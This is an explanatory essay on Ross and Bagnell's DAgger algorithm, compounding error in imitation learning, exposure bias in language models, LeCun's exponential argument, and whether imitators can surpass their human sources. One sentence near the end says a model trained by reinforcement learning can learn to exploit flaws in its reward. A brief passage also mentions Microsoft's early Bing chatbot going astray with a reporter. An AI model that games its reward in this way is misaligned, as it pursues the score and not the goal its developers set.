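# J. Andrew Bagnell's DAgger and the debate over compounding error in language models

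## Why copying an expert can fail, and how DAgger corrects it

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of someone who already does it well. It suits tasks, such as driving, that people can demonstrate more easily than they can write down as rules. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced an imitation-learning algorithm called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) and analyzed why plain copying can go badly wrong over a long run of decisions. Their examples were video games and handwriting. The analysis was later used in arguments about language models, because these also learn from sequences that people produced and then have to continue sequences of their own.

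J. Andrew (Drew) Bagnell is a roboticist with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, where he remains a consulting professor. He co-founded the autonomous-vehicle company Aurora and is its chief scientist.

### How a good copy drives off the road

A program can learn to steer a car in a video game by copying a person's driving. Several times a second, it receives an image of the road and outputs a steering angle. A rule that gives an action for each situation is a *policy*, and the person being copied is the *demonstrator*, or expert. The number of decisions in one run is the *horizon*, T. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for instance 1 whenever the car is off the road and 0 otherwise. J(π) is the expected total cost of a run under the policy π, so it lies between 0 and T, and J(π*) is the same quantity for the expert.

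The obvious method is *behaviour cloning*, which uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a policy to recorded images, each paired with the steering angle the expert chose. This fails on the driving game, and Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, rules out the common explanations. A linear predictor was adequate for the steering decisions, so the model was not too simple. Its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error, so it had not overfitted. A very large training set did not help either.

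A learner trained on recordings of a person driving will sooner or later steer a little differently from that person. The car then leaves the middle of the road, and the next image is of a kind that rarely occurs in the recordings. The learner is more likely to make errors on such images, and another error takes the car into a situation even less like the recorded ones. Supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, but here the learner's own actions shift the distribution. Dean Pomerleau met this problem in the late 1980s, when he trained a small neural network to steer Carnegie Mellon's NavLab vehicle from camera images. He dealt with it partly by generating synthetic examples.

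### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get, and the 2011 paper restates their result as its Theorem 2.1. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations that the *expert* meets. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in situations the expert encounters and the error rate ε still applies. The chance of a mistake in a run of T steps is therefore at most Tε. After a mistake, the learner may be somewhere the expert never went, where a low ε is no guarantee of good performance. In the worst case, it incurs the maximum loss of 1 on every remaining step, which adds at most T. Multiplying the two bounds gives T²ε.

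The T²ε term can't be halved, even though a mistake midway leaves only half the run to spoil, because ε is an average over the whole run and all of the error may fall on the first step. Ross and Bagnell gave an example with a total cost of (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε, which is the expected cost for a learner that fails completely from the start with probability εT and otherwise does as well as the expert. Without further assumptions, therefore, no bound can grow more slowly than quadratically in T.

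Kääriäinen had found the same growth in 2006 in a setting much closer to text. A learner predicts a sequence of binary symbols, each from the one before. During training the previous symbol is always the correct one, while at test time it is whatever the learner itself has just produced. Suppose the correct sequence simply alternates between 0 and 1. One slip puts the learner out of phase. From then on it applies the right rule to the wrong input, and every symbol is wrong until a further slip happens to put it back in phase. Position t is wrong when the number of slips so far is odd, which has probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2, and adding this up over the sequence gives the expected number of mistakes:

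T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that comes to about 4.7 mistakes. Without compounding, there would be Tε = 0.1, and the general bound allows 10. Roughly nine runs in ten contain no mistakes, while the rest average about fifty wrong symbols. At T = 1,000, with the same ε, the formula gives about 284 mistakes, compared with one without compounding.

The bound describes the worst case, and error will stay far below it in tasks where mistakes fade quickly. Bagnell advises reading T as an "effective" horizon, meaning how long any one mistake can go on doing damage, rather than as the number of decisions.

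### What DAgger does

Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper already proposed two remedies. *Forward training* trains a separate policy for each time step, in order, on the situations the earlier policies produce. This stops the compounding, but it requires T policies, which rules it out for long or open-ended tasks. The other method, SMILe, builds a random mixture of policies over many rounds and gradually withdraws the expert. Some policies in the mixture are worse than others, and the resulting controller can be unstable.

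DAgger keeps the principle of training on the situations the learner reaches, and produces one deterministic policy. It works as follows.

1. Start with an empty dataset and any policy at all.
2. In round i, run a mixture of expert and learner for T steps: at each step the expert acts with probability β_i and the learner's current policy acts otherwise. Usually β_1 = 1, so that the first round is an ordinary demonstration. After that β can shrink geometrically or drop straight to 0. The theory only requires that its average over the rounds tend to 0.
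3. For every situation visited, record the action that the expert would choose there. When the learner is driving, this answer goes into the data and does not move the steering wheel.
4. Add the new pairs to all the pairs from earlier rounds.
5. Train the next policy on the whole collection by supervised learning, and return to step 2.
6. After N rounds, keep whichever policy performs best on validation runs.

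If the learner drifts towards the edge of the road in one round, the next training set includes how the expert would steer back. Keeping the old data stops the new policy from losing abilities it already had.

The proof uses online learning, where an algorithm picks a policy in each round and only then incurs a loss. An algorithm has *no regret* if its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Retraining on all the data so far has this property when the loss is strongly convex, as it is for regularised linear regression. In DAgger, the loss in each round is the policy's error on situations from that round's own runs. If ε_N is the error of the best single policy on the pooled situations from all N rounds, no regret means that the policies DAgger produces have an average error close to ε_N, each measured on its own situations. At least one of them must be as good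 as the average, and that policy has a low error in the situations it will actually encounter, which behaviour cloning does not guarantee.

One more quantity turns this error rate into a cost. The *recovery cost*, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over right after it. Imagine handing control from the expert to the learner one step at a time. Each handover adds at most u, and only when the two disagree, so T handovers at error rate ε add at most uTε. With enough rounds (of the order of uT, ignoring logarithms and assuming unlimited data in each round) some policy in the sequence satisfies

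J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1),

where O(1) is a constant that does not grow with the horizon.

Growth in T instead of T² is a large gain, but it depends on certain conditions, including having someone available to label the learner's situations. This is awkward for human drivers, who must give quick steering commands without feeling the car respond. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), which Bagnell co-wrote, calls such querying impractical in many settings.

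ε_N can also differ from ε because the pooled data include the difficult situations the learner got itself into, and a simple model may be unable to fit both those and normal driving. DAgger does not make up for a model's lack of capacity. According to Bagnell, either the learner ends up with a policy that matches the teacher to within about Tε errors, or the supervised problem becomes too hard to solve at error ε.

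The size of u matters just as much. If a policy is scored by how often it disagrees with the expert, u is at most 1. It also stays small when the expert can recover from the learner's mistake within a few steps. If the expert cannot recover, u grows in proportion to T, and the guarantee is again quadratic in T.

Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, used the example of a road beside a cliff to show a related weakness in DAgger, which counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Once a car is in free fall, the expert just holds the wheel straight, which is easy to imitate, so a policy that drives off the cliff at once could score very well on agreement. Their variant, AggreVaTe, tries out an action, lets the expert finish the run, and trains the learner on the cost that the expert then incurs. AggreVaTe can also fail when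 the choice is between a short narrow road along the cliff and a long safe one. The expert handles the narrow road with ease, so its cost is low, and the learner may take it without being able to stay on it.

### The experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two games and a handwriting task. One game was Super Tux Kart, a racing game, played on a floating track where the kart could fall off at any point. A human supplied joystick positions, and the learner was a linear controller that set the steering five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 data points. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the human's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. Bagnell later said it failed three to four times per lap. SMILe still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds, while DAgger almost never fell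 after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In these 2011 runs, the human drove the first lap (β = 1) and the learner drove all the later ones (β = 0). A popular account in Understanding AI, drawn from Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*, instead describes Ross and the program swapping control at random, which corresponds to a β between 0 and 1.

For Super Mario Bros., the expert was a near-optimal planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The learner saw only features of the screen and decided which of four buttons to press. Performance was measured by the average distance Mario covered on randomly generated stages, each around 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the data contained no example of Mario standing right against one, and the policy trained by behaviour cloning would walk up to an obstacle and stay there.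 DAgger reached an average of 2,980 when the expert withdrew after the first round, and 3,030 when β halved each round. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell suspect that occasional help from the expert freed Mario in the early rounds and so made the data more varied.

The handwriting task is the closest of the three to language. The data held about 6,600 words, or more than 52,000 characters, and the program read each word from left to right, using its guess for the previous letter as an extra input. A classifier that looked at each letter alone got 82% of characters right. Training with the correct previous letter as input, which is behaviour cloning, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. The mismatch between training and use therefore did some harm, but far less than on the race track. One likely reason is that the 128-pixel image of the current letter doesn't depend on earlier guesses,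 so a wrong guess can corrupt only the part of the input that encodes the previous letter.

Before DAgger appeared in 2011, *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) had already treated labelling tasks as imitation. Its algorithm, SEARN, turns problems with many interlocking outputs, such as parsing a sentence, into a series of simple classification problems, with a guarantee that good performance on those carries over to the whole. The "expert" is the correct answer in the training data, and the environment only passes earlier predictions on as inputs to later ones. Ross and colleagues adopted this view and compared DAgger with SEARN. DAgger did better on Super Mario Bros. at every setting they tried, while SEARN at its best settings performed about as well on handwriting.

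### From steering to text

A language model fits the same scheme. The situation is the prefix (all the text so far), the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), the demonstrator is the human writer, and the horizon is the number of tokens. Ordinary training is behaviour cloning, because the model learns to predict each token of a human-written document from the tokens before it. This training measures ε on the writers' prefixes, but in use the model appends each token it generates to the prefix and predicts the next one from the result. Researchers on text generation call this mismatch *exposure bias*.

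In *Understanding AI*, Timothy B. Lee compares a language model to the kart. A bad token leaves the model with a prefix less like its training data, which makes another bad token more likely. Lee suspects that this is how Microsoft's early Bing chatbot went astray in a two-hour conversation with a *New York Times* reporter, but this is a conjecture about one incident, and no measurement supports it.

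DAgger's setting maps onto language models less closely in three respects. A driver in a given spot has more or less one right steering angle, but a writer could continue most sentences in many ways, so a token that differs from the recorded one need not be a mistake. The expert is also unavailable when a model trains on existing text. Nobody can ask whoever wrote an old web page how they would continue a paragraph that a model has spoiled, so step 3 of DAgger has no direct counterpart, and language-model versions of the method need another source of corrections. Finally, the recovery cost varies widely between pieces of writing. A competent writer who takes over after a clumsy adjective loses almost nothing, but after a false step in a proof, everything that follows may be worthless unless the writer is free to go back and say that the step was wrong.

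## Whether errors compound when a language model reads its own text

In April 2024 Bagnell gave a talk at New York University with the same title as the 2015 article, *An Invitation to Imitation*. The abstract lists large language models and self-driving vehicles as systems in which "a learner's outputs influence that learner's own inputs", so that errors can compound. Bagnell attributes the problem to "non-realizability", which means that the learner cannot reproduce the demonstrator exactly, perhaps because the data are limited, the model is too simple, or the demonstrator had information the learner lacks. All of this plausibly holds for language models. How much their errors compound in practice is an empirical question that researchers on text generation had by then debated for nearly a decade.

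### An early remedy that kept the old label

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues at Google warned in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) that errors could build up quickly along a generated sequence. They replaced some of the original words in the training prefixes with the model's own guesses, and increased the share of guesses as training went on. This improved results on several tasks, and the team used it in its winning entry to a 2015 image-captioning competition.

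Scheduled sampling resembles DAgger but uses different labels. In the algorithm given in *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019), the target at each position is always the original text's word at that position. Suppose the original is "He left the house at noon" and the model guesses "at" for the third word. The prefix is now "He left at", but the next target is still "house". Under DAgger, the writer would choose how to continue from "He left at", and might choose "noon".

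Keeping the original label is harmless in a task like Ross and colleagues' handwriting test, where the image determines the correct letter regardless of the program's earlier guesses. But in open-ended text, the right next word depends on the preceding words, so scheduled sampling can train a model to produce sentences that nobody would write.

### What the measurements found

A text of T tokens has a total error of Tε if errors do not accumulate and T²ε in the worst case. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, measured where a real model falls between the two. They gave the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, 20,000 Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens each and had it continue them up to a maximum length of 512 tokens. Scoring each step requires the demonstrator's probabilities for the next token. Nobody has these for human writers, so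 they used a second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, as the demonstrator.

Total error grew faster than text length, along a curve that Arora and colleagues call near-quadratic, but the excess over Tε was modest. It was 61% when the model always picked its most probable token (greedy decoding) and 39% when it drew tokens at random according to its own probabilities. The quadratic bound would allow an excess of 49,900% for a 500-token text.

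ε concerns only human-written prefixes, so the decoding rule does not affect it. The gap between 61% and 39% must therefore come from the text the model wrote itself. Greedy decoding tends to get stuck in repetition. In one example, GPT-2 writes the same sentence about the breaking of a blockade over and over.

Perplexity, the usual score for language models, doesn't capture this because it measures how well a model predicts held-out human text, which makes it another way of expressing ε. In Arora and colleagues' data, the logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the per-step error on human prefixes, but only 0.40 with the per-step error on the model's own prefixes. The study's weak point is its stand-in, which is also a GPT-2. Its probabilities are least reliable on odd, machine-written prefixes, where the measurement most depends on them.

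Three years earlier, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had concluded in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* that the problem was probably overestimated. They trained a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on Wikipedia and had it continue either a human-written prefix or one of its own. If errors accumulate, the human prefix's advantage should grow with prefix length. On automatic scores of the next 20 words, the advantage was about 1% or less at every length from 20 to 60 words, and prefixes of up to 100 words gave similar results. Human raters rated the quality of the continuations 3.61 out of 5 after a 60-word human prefix and 3.59 after a machine-written one. Shuffling the words of the prefix lowered one of the automatic scores by 6 to 10%, but the effect shrank as the model kept writing, a pattern He and colleagues call *self-recovery*.

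These two results are closer than they look. The excess that Arora and colleagues measured grew roughly in proportion to length, so 39% at about 500 tokens would mean about 5% at 60. In a test that compares probabilities, as Arora's does, He and colleagues found that the model did up to 3% worse on its own prefixes. They looked at short stretches of text, and they acknowledge that a model that ignored its prefix altogether would pass under their method.

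In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on a task where mistakes are unambiguous. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives a number for each of a set of five-letter words. Each turn names one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

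A constant error rate would also produce a decline, so Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that an old error did not count twice. With a fully correct history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100. The models made more new mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers, and greater size did not eliminate this effect. The error rate here depends on the learner's own past errors, as in Ross and Bagnell's analysis.

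Wrong answers in the history did not lower the accuracy of models that reason before they answer. With its "thinking" mode on, Qwen3 was as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get answers right, whereas ordinary training rewards likely continuations. Another is that each turn started without the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out the total again. The second explanation has some support, because the written reasoning did not refer to old answers and deleting the history also helped the non-thinking models. Telling a model to check its answers did not fully solve the problem.

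### LeCun's exponential

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a better-known argument against language models that is easy to confuse with Ross and Bagnell's. In the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, lets e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

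(1 − e)^n.

If each token independently has a probability e = 0.001 of being wrong, the chance that an answer is correct halves about every 693 tokens, and a 2,000-token answer would be correct about 14% of the time. LeCun concludes that autoregressive models, which generate one token after another, are "doomed" without a major redesign.

Ross and Bagnell's bound concerns the expected cost of a run, and it grows quadratically because of distribution shift. LeCun's formula gives the probability that a run contains no fatal error. It keeps e constant throughout the run, so it doesn't account for distribution shift. DAgger teaches a learner what to do after a mistake, which the formula doesn't represent. In the formula, any training, including DAgger, can only make e smaller, and the probability still falls exponentially with the length of the run. Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion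 from the same algebra, that each halving of a small e doubles the length of task a model can complete.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions behind the formula: e is constant, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. The third matters most. LeCun has since made the second explicit, adding "assuming independence of errors" to slides from September 2025 quoted by the trade outlet PPC Land. The running-total experiment shows that errors need not be independent, though for the models without reasoning this dependence makes the problem worse.

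Suppose a model goes off course with probability 0.001 per token and, once off course, recovers with probability 0.1 per token. In the long run it spends 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1), or about 1%, of its steps off course, and this share is the same for 1,000 tokens as for 100,000. Each departure lasts ten tokens on average, which corresponds to a recovery cost u of about 10, so the linear bound uTε is also about 1% of T.

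The chance that a 10,000-token text contains no slips is still only about 1 in 22,000. LeCun's formula gives this chance correctly, but it matters little to a reader who only needs the final answer to be correct. Some slips may be impossible to repair. If one in a hundred is, the chance of success again falls exponentially, with e = 0.00001, and halves about every 69,000 tokens. Miranda proposes using language models paired with an automatic checker to test whether a mathematical model that includes repair fits real success rates better than LeCun's curve, but gives no results.

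*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a forum post, reproduces a comment by a user, Razied, who sided with LeCun and cited the DAgger paper. Razied's example was a model that writes a chess analysis and incorrectly states that the queen has been captured. Chess books don't make that kind of mistake, so the model continues as if the statement were true and makes more errors. As a remedy, Razied imagined essentially what DAgger does: inserting passages written by the model into every physics book and having people write the corrections that should follow. Razied thought the dataset would never exist because it would have to be many times the size of the internet.

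The post's author doubts that it would need to be so large. A model only has to correct small deviations, since doing so stops mistakes as they begin. Human text may already contain enough of the patterns of human thought for a model to learn this by imitation. The author admits this is speculative.

Another commenter objected that models reasoning in writing sometimes put down a wrong estimate and then correct it. The probability of a wrong answer then rises and falls again, which cannot happen in LeCun's formula. Razied accepted this but claimed instead that a long generated text becomes exponentially improbable by the standards of human writing, by a factor of e^(−nτ), where e is the base of natural logarithms and τ depends on how far the model differs from human writers. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that errors compound. The factor's logarithm, −nτ, is proportional to length,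 and a model with the same slight inaccuracy at every token would produce the same pattern.

LeCun's argument covers every autoregressive model, however it is trained, so the performance of current models on long tasks is relevant evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled humans up to 27 hours. If a model needed 100,000 tokens for such a task, the formula would put e at about 7 in a million. These results make it hard to maintain that long outputs must fail, but they don't contradict Ross and Bagnell's bound, which concerns pure imitators. The models METR tested have also had reinforcement learning, and on software tasks an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again.

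### When the quadratic bound applies

Spencer and colleagues worked out which conditions lead to the worst case of T²ε. In the easiest situation, the expert is *realizable*, meaning that some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the expert's policy exactly. Enough data can then drive ε to zero, leaving no errors to compound. Common imitation learning benchmarks met this condition, and plain behaviour cloning did very well on them.

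A *misspecified* learner cannot reproduce the expert, so some error remains however much data it gets. What matters then is whether the expert's recordings cover the situations that the learner gets itself into. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the learner visits a situation and how often the expert does. Spencer and colleagues prove that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + min(TCuε, T²ε).

With T = 1,000, ε = 0.001, u = 10 and C = 5, the first term is 50 and the second is 1,000. If the learner reaches situations that the expert never enters, C is infinite and only the second term, T²ε, is left. The learner then cannot avoid compounding errors without consulting the expert again.

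It isn't obvious where text belongs. Human writing covers many kinds of mistake, since people misremember things, contradict themselves and publish corrections. But each situation here is an entire prefix, and any steady difference between the model and the writers makes C grow exponentially with length, by much the same calculation as Razied's. For long texts the bound is then no better than T²ε. A model may still do well if it treats an unfamiliar prefix like similar ones it has seen, but the bound doesn't account for this.

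Spencer and colleagues' main example of a feedback loop is a car that learns when to brake. A driver who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so the previous action predicts the current one very well. A learner that can see its previous action comes to rely on it and neglects the traffic light, yet still has a low error on the recordings. On the road, one mistaken touch of the brake leads the car to brake again, and it keeps braking. Roboticists call this *latching*. Spencer and colleagues argue that it is ordinary distribution shift, made worse because the learner's few errors occur where they lead to more errors. Other researchers had attributed it to confusion about what causes the driver's actions. GPT-2's endlessly repeated sentence and the running totals that get worse after earlier wrong answers look very similar to latching.

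Foster, Block and Misra reached a more favourable result for cloning in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). The usual proof bounds the chance of at least one mistake in a run by Tε, which is too pessimistic if mistakes cluster. Foster and colleagues bound this chance directly. The expert and learner face the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement during a run is the same whichever is in control. A guarantee obtained on the expert's runs therefore also holds for the learner's.

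Their learner minimises the *logarithmic loss*, which is also the standard loss for language models: the penalty at each step is −log of the probability that the learner gave to the expert's action. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, after n demonstrations,

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here J stands for reward instead of cost, R is the most reward that a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from. The horizon does not appear. If each step earns its own reward, R grows with T, and the total loss grows linearly.

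The guarantee depends on realizability, meaning that the learner can represent the expert's policy. It also depends on the learner sharing its parameters across steps, as a transformer does, since otherwise the number of candidate policies grows with the horizon. Writers don't always choose the same next word, and when the expert is random in this way, the loss shrinks more slowly, in general as 1/√n. It is still independent of the horizon if R is fixed. But if the learner can't represent the expert's policy and its unavoidable error is a per-step disagreement with the expert, the extra factor of T returns.

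Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and longer horizons did not make the imitator noticeably worse. In a small text experiment, one transformer learned to complete strings of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order, and a second transformer of the same design imitated it. The reward was 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise, but this time the imitator did get worse as the number of symbols to be added rose from 10 to 40.

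Their explanation is that longer strings need a more complicated policy, which is harder to learn from the same number of examples. A measure of the expert network's complexity, based on the size of its weights, also increased with length, but this is indirect evidence. The choice of brackets also matters, because text later in the string can't correct a wrong closing bracket. The experiment doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that errors can still rise with length under a guarantee that doesn't include T.

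Misspecification is the more realistic assumption for a model of human writing. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that with any next-token-style objective, a learner's error can exceed that of the best model in its class by a factor of order T. Other objectives can in principle keep the factor constant, but the computation may be infeasible. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) showed a harsher result for robots in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. When actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does, the error of a simple imitator can grow exponentially with the horizon. This result does not apply to language models, because tokens are discrete.

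## Whether an imitator of human text can match or exceed the writers

Ross and Bagnell's analysis supports the objection that an imitator will not stay true to the people it copies, but not the objection, easily confused with it, that an imitator can never do better than them. Their quadratic bound limits how much worse than the expert a learner can be, but not how much better. The error rate ε counts every disagreement with the expert, including those where the learner chose better. For example, a program that copied a driver's steering but left out the occasional swerve would have a positive ε and perform better than the driver.

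### The argument for a ceiling

Next-token training reaches its lowest possible loss when the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which people continue each prefix. Text sampled from a perfectly trained model should therefore be as good as human text on average, and no better. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this. Suppose k experts answer questions, and each is equally likely to have answered any given one. The ideal model's distribution f̂ is then the average of the experts' distributions, and its expected score R is the average of their scores:

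R(f̂) = (R(f₁) + … + R(f_k))/k.

An average cannot exceed its largest member, so at least one expert does as well as the model.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, considered imitation as a way to build AI systems that act as their users intend, since an agent that copies well-behaved people closely enough should behave well too. But they doubted that imitation could compete with other methods in the long run, partly because an imitator is generally limited to the performance of the people it copies, and partly because much of an expert's thinking is hard to see in the expert's actions. They thought an imitator might still outperform people by working faster and more consistently, and suggested using imitators as research assistants.

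Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has a related objection. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he describes language models as mimics of people. He argues that their training gives them no goal in the world, so nothing defines the right thing to say, and that they do not learn from what happens after they say something. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports a similar view, that people generate new knowledge through experience and language models cannot. This view about the source of new knowledge does not strictly imply that a model cannot exceed the writers it imitates, since it might still use existing knowledge better than any one of them does.

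### Pooling many writers

Zhang and colleagues' proof covers plain sampling, where the model picks each option with the probability it has learned. A setting called *temperature*, τ, changes these probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A low temperature favours the likelier options.

Suppose writers face a choice between two answers and get it right 60% of the time. A model that imitates them exactly is also right 60% of the time under plain sampling. At τ = 0.5, the odds become 0.36 to 0.16, and the model is right about 69% of the time. If it always takes the likelier answer, it is always right. But where writers are right only 40% of the time, the model is right about 31% of the time at τ = 0.5, and never right if it always takes the likelier answer.

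A low temperature thus works like a majority vote, which can be more accurate than every voter if the voters are ignorant of different things. For example, ten specialists might answer questions with four options each. Each specialist knows a different one of ten subjects and guesses at random in the other nine, and so scores 32.5%. On any question, the nine guessers spread their votes evenly and the one who knows adds a vote for the correct answer, so the top choice is always right. If the guessers shared a misconception, they would outvote the one who knows nine to one.

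Zhang and colleagues tested pooling on chess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on move lists from Lichess games, using only players below a chosen rating. The models received no board, rules or ratings. With the temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at about 1500. At higher temperatures, including plain sampling, they did not surpass the players they learned from. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them even at low temperature.

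The improvement was concentrated in a few positions, which fits the idea that weak players' blunders differ and so cancel out. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 model failed because the players it learned from were too alike. A 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but random slips alone don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Moves in the higher-rated games did vary less, though this could be measured only in positions that many games share. They say the experiment shows that errors were removed and gives no evidence of ideas beyond those of a human expert.

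Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this effect *skill denoising* in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, and distinguish it from *skill selection* and *skill generalization*. They generated training data from simulated experts with different areas of knowledge, and again found that diversity in the data helped a model surpass its sources.

Pooling is harder with ordinary text, because temperature acts on individual tokens rather than whole answers. If the 60% of writers who are right split evenly among three openings, and the other 40% all use a fourth, the most likely opening leads to the wrong answer. Low temperatures also encourage the repetition that Arora and colleagues measured in GPT-2.

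A model can also favour some writers over others. If a tenth of writers are right 90% of the time and the rest 50%, plain sampling is right 54% of the time. A prefix that reads like the work of the better group could raise this to 90%. Some selection happens without prompting, because chemists write much of the text about chemistry. Zhang and colleagues' proof excludes this selection by topic by assuming that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, and they note that a model might surpass its experts without that assumption. Selection can take a model past the average writer, but to exceed the best ones, it has to draw on different people for different questions.

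### Text that is harder to predict than to write

The ceiling argument relies on the assumption that the model and the writer face the same task. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) pointed out that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. The writer chose the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model predicting the page sees the product before the factors, so it has to factorise the product, which is far harder. A perfect predictor could therefore factorise a new product given as a prompt, even if the writer couldn't.

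This shows that the training objective has no cap at human level, but it doesn't show that training produces such a predictor. A model that can't factorise can spread its probability over the possible digits, which gives it a higher loss on a few rare lines of text but still a very low loss overall. The network may also be unable to carry out the calculation in the steps available to it, or training may never find the right weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that stressing next-token prediction confuses levels, since people are predictors of their next sensation in the same sense.

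In 2026 AI models solved well-known open problems in mathematics, so they have clearly gone beyond the text they learned from. This doesn't show whether imitation alone could do the same, because their developers had also trained them with reinforcement learning, which can take advantage of proofs usually being easier to check than to find. Sutton also treats mathematics as a special case, in which a model can have the goal of finding a proof.

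### Asserting without knowing

A model that imitates human text perfectly can still be less reliable than the people who wrote it, because they had evidence that the model lacks. Leo Gao, in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, explains how this leads a model to fabricate details. Suppose 95% of biographies give an exact year of birth, because the biographer looked it up, and 5% give an approximate one. A model that lacks this information about an obscure person should hedge or request the information. If it imitates biographers faithfully, it will state an exact year 95% of the time, and that year will be a guess.

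In symbols, if h is the information that the writer had and the model lacks, the model's probability for a text x is

P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h).

Sampling from P(x) is equivalent to guessing h and then writing as if h had been observed. The model's probabilities may be perfectly accurate forecasts of what a biographer would write, but the reader sees only a single year, stated with a biographer's confidence.

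The opposite mismatch occurs when a model knows more than the writer. It will collect information it doesn't need and then give the worse answer the writer would have given. Gao expects both problems to persist in superhuman imitators, because the imitation objective never rewards a model for matching its confidence to its own knowledge. Reinforcement learning does, since an overconfident or underconfident agent gets less reward, but a model can also learn to exploit flaws in the reward.

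### When a model takes its own guess as evidence

Once the model has written down a guess, the guess becomes part of the prefix. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses what happens next with a game in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so the opened box contains the prize in every recording. The model trained on these recordings has no information about where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. Because box 1 always held the prize when the expert opened it, the model then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

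The mistake is to *condition* on the action, treating it as a clue to what the expert knew. Because the model chose the box without that knowledge, it should treat the choice as an *intervention*, written do(a) in the mathematics of causation. With θ for the location of the prize, the two calculations are

P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) and P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ).

An intervention leaves the model's beliefs about the prize unchanged until it sees what is in the box.

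Over many steps, the error can outweigh the evidence. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines, where the best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If the model tries machine 3 and gets nothing, the odds that machine 3 is best, relative to any other machine, should fall to a third of what they were. But a model that treats its own choice as evidence also multiplies those odds by six, because an expert would be six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it were the best, so the odds double despite the failure. In one simulated run, such a model played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. In all three runs where the model treated its past choices as interventions, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end.

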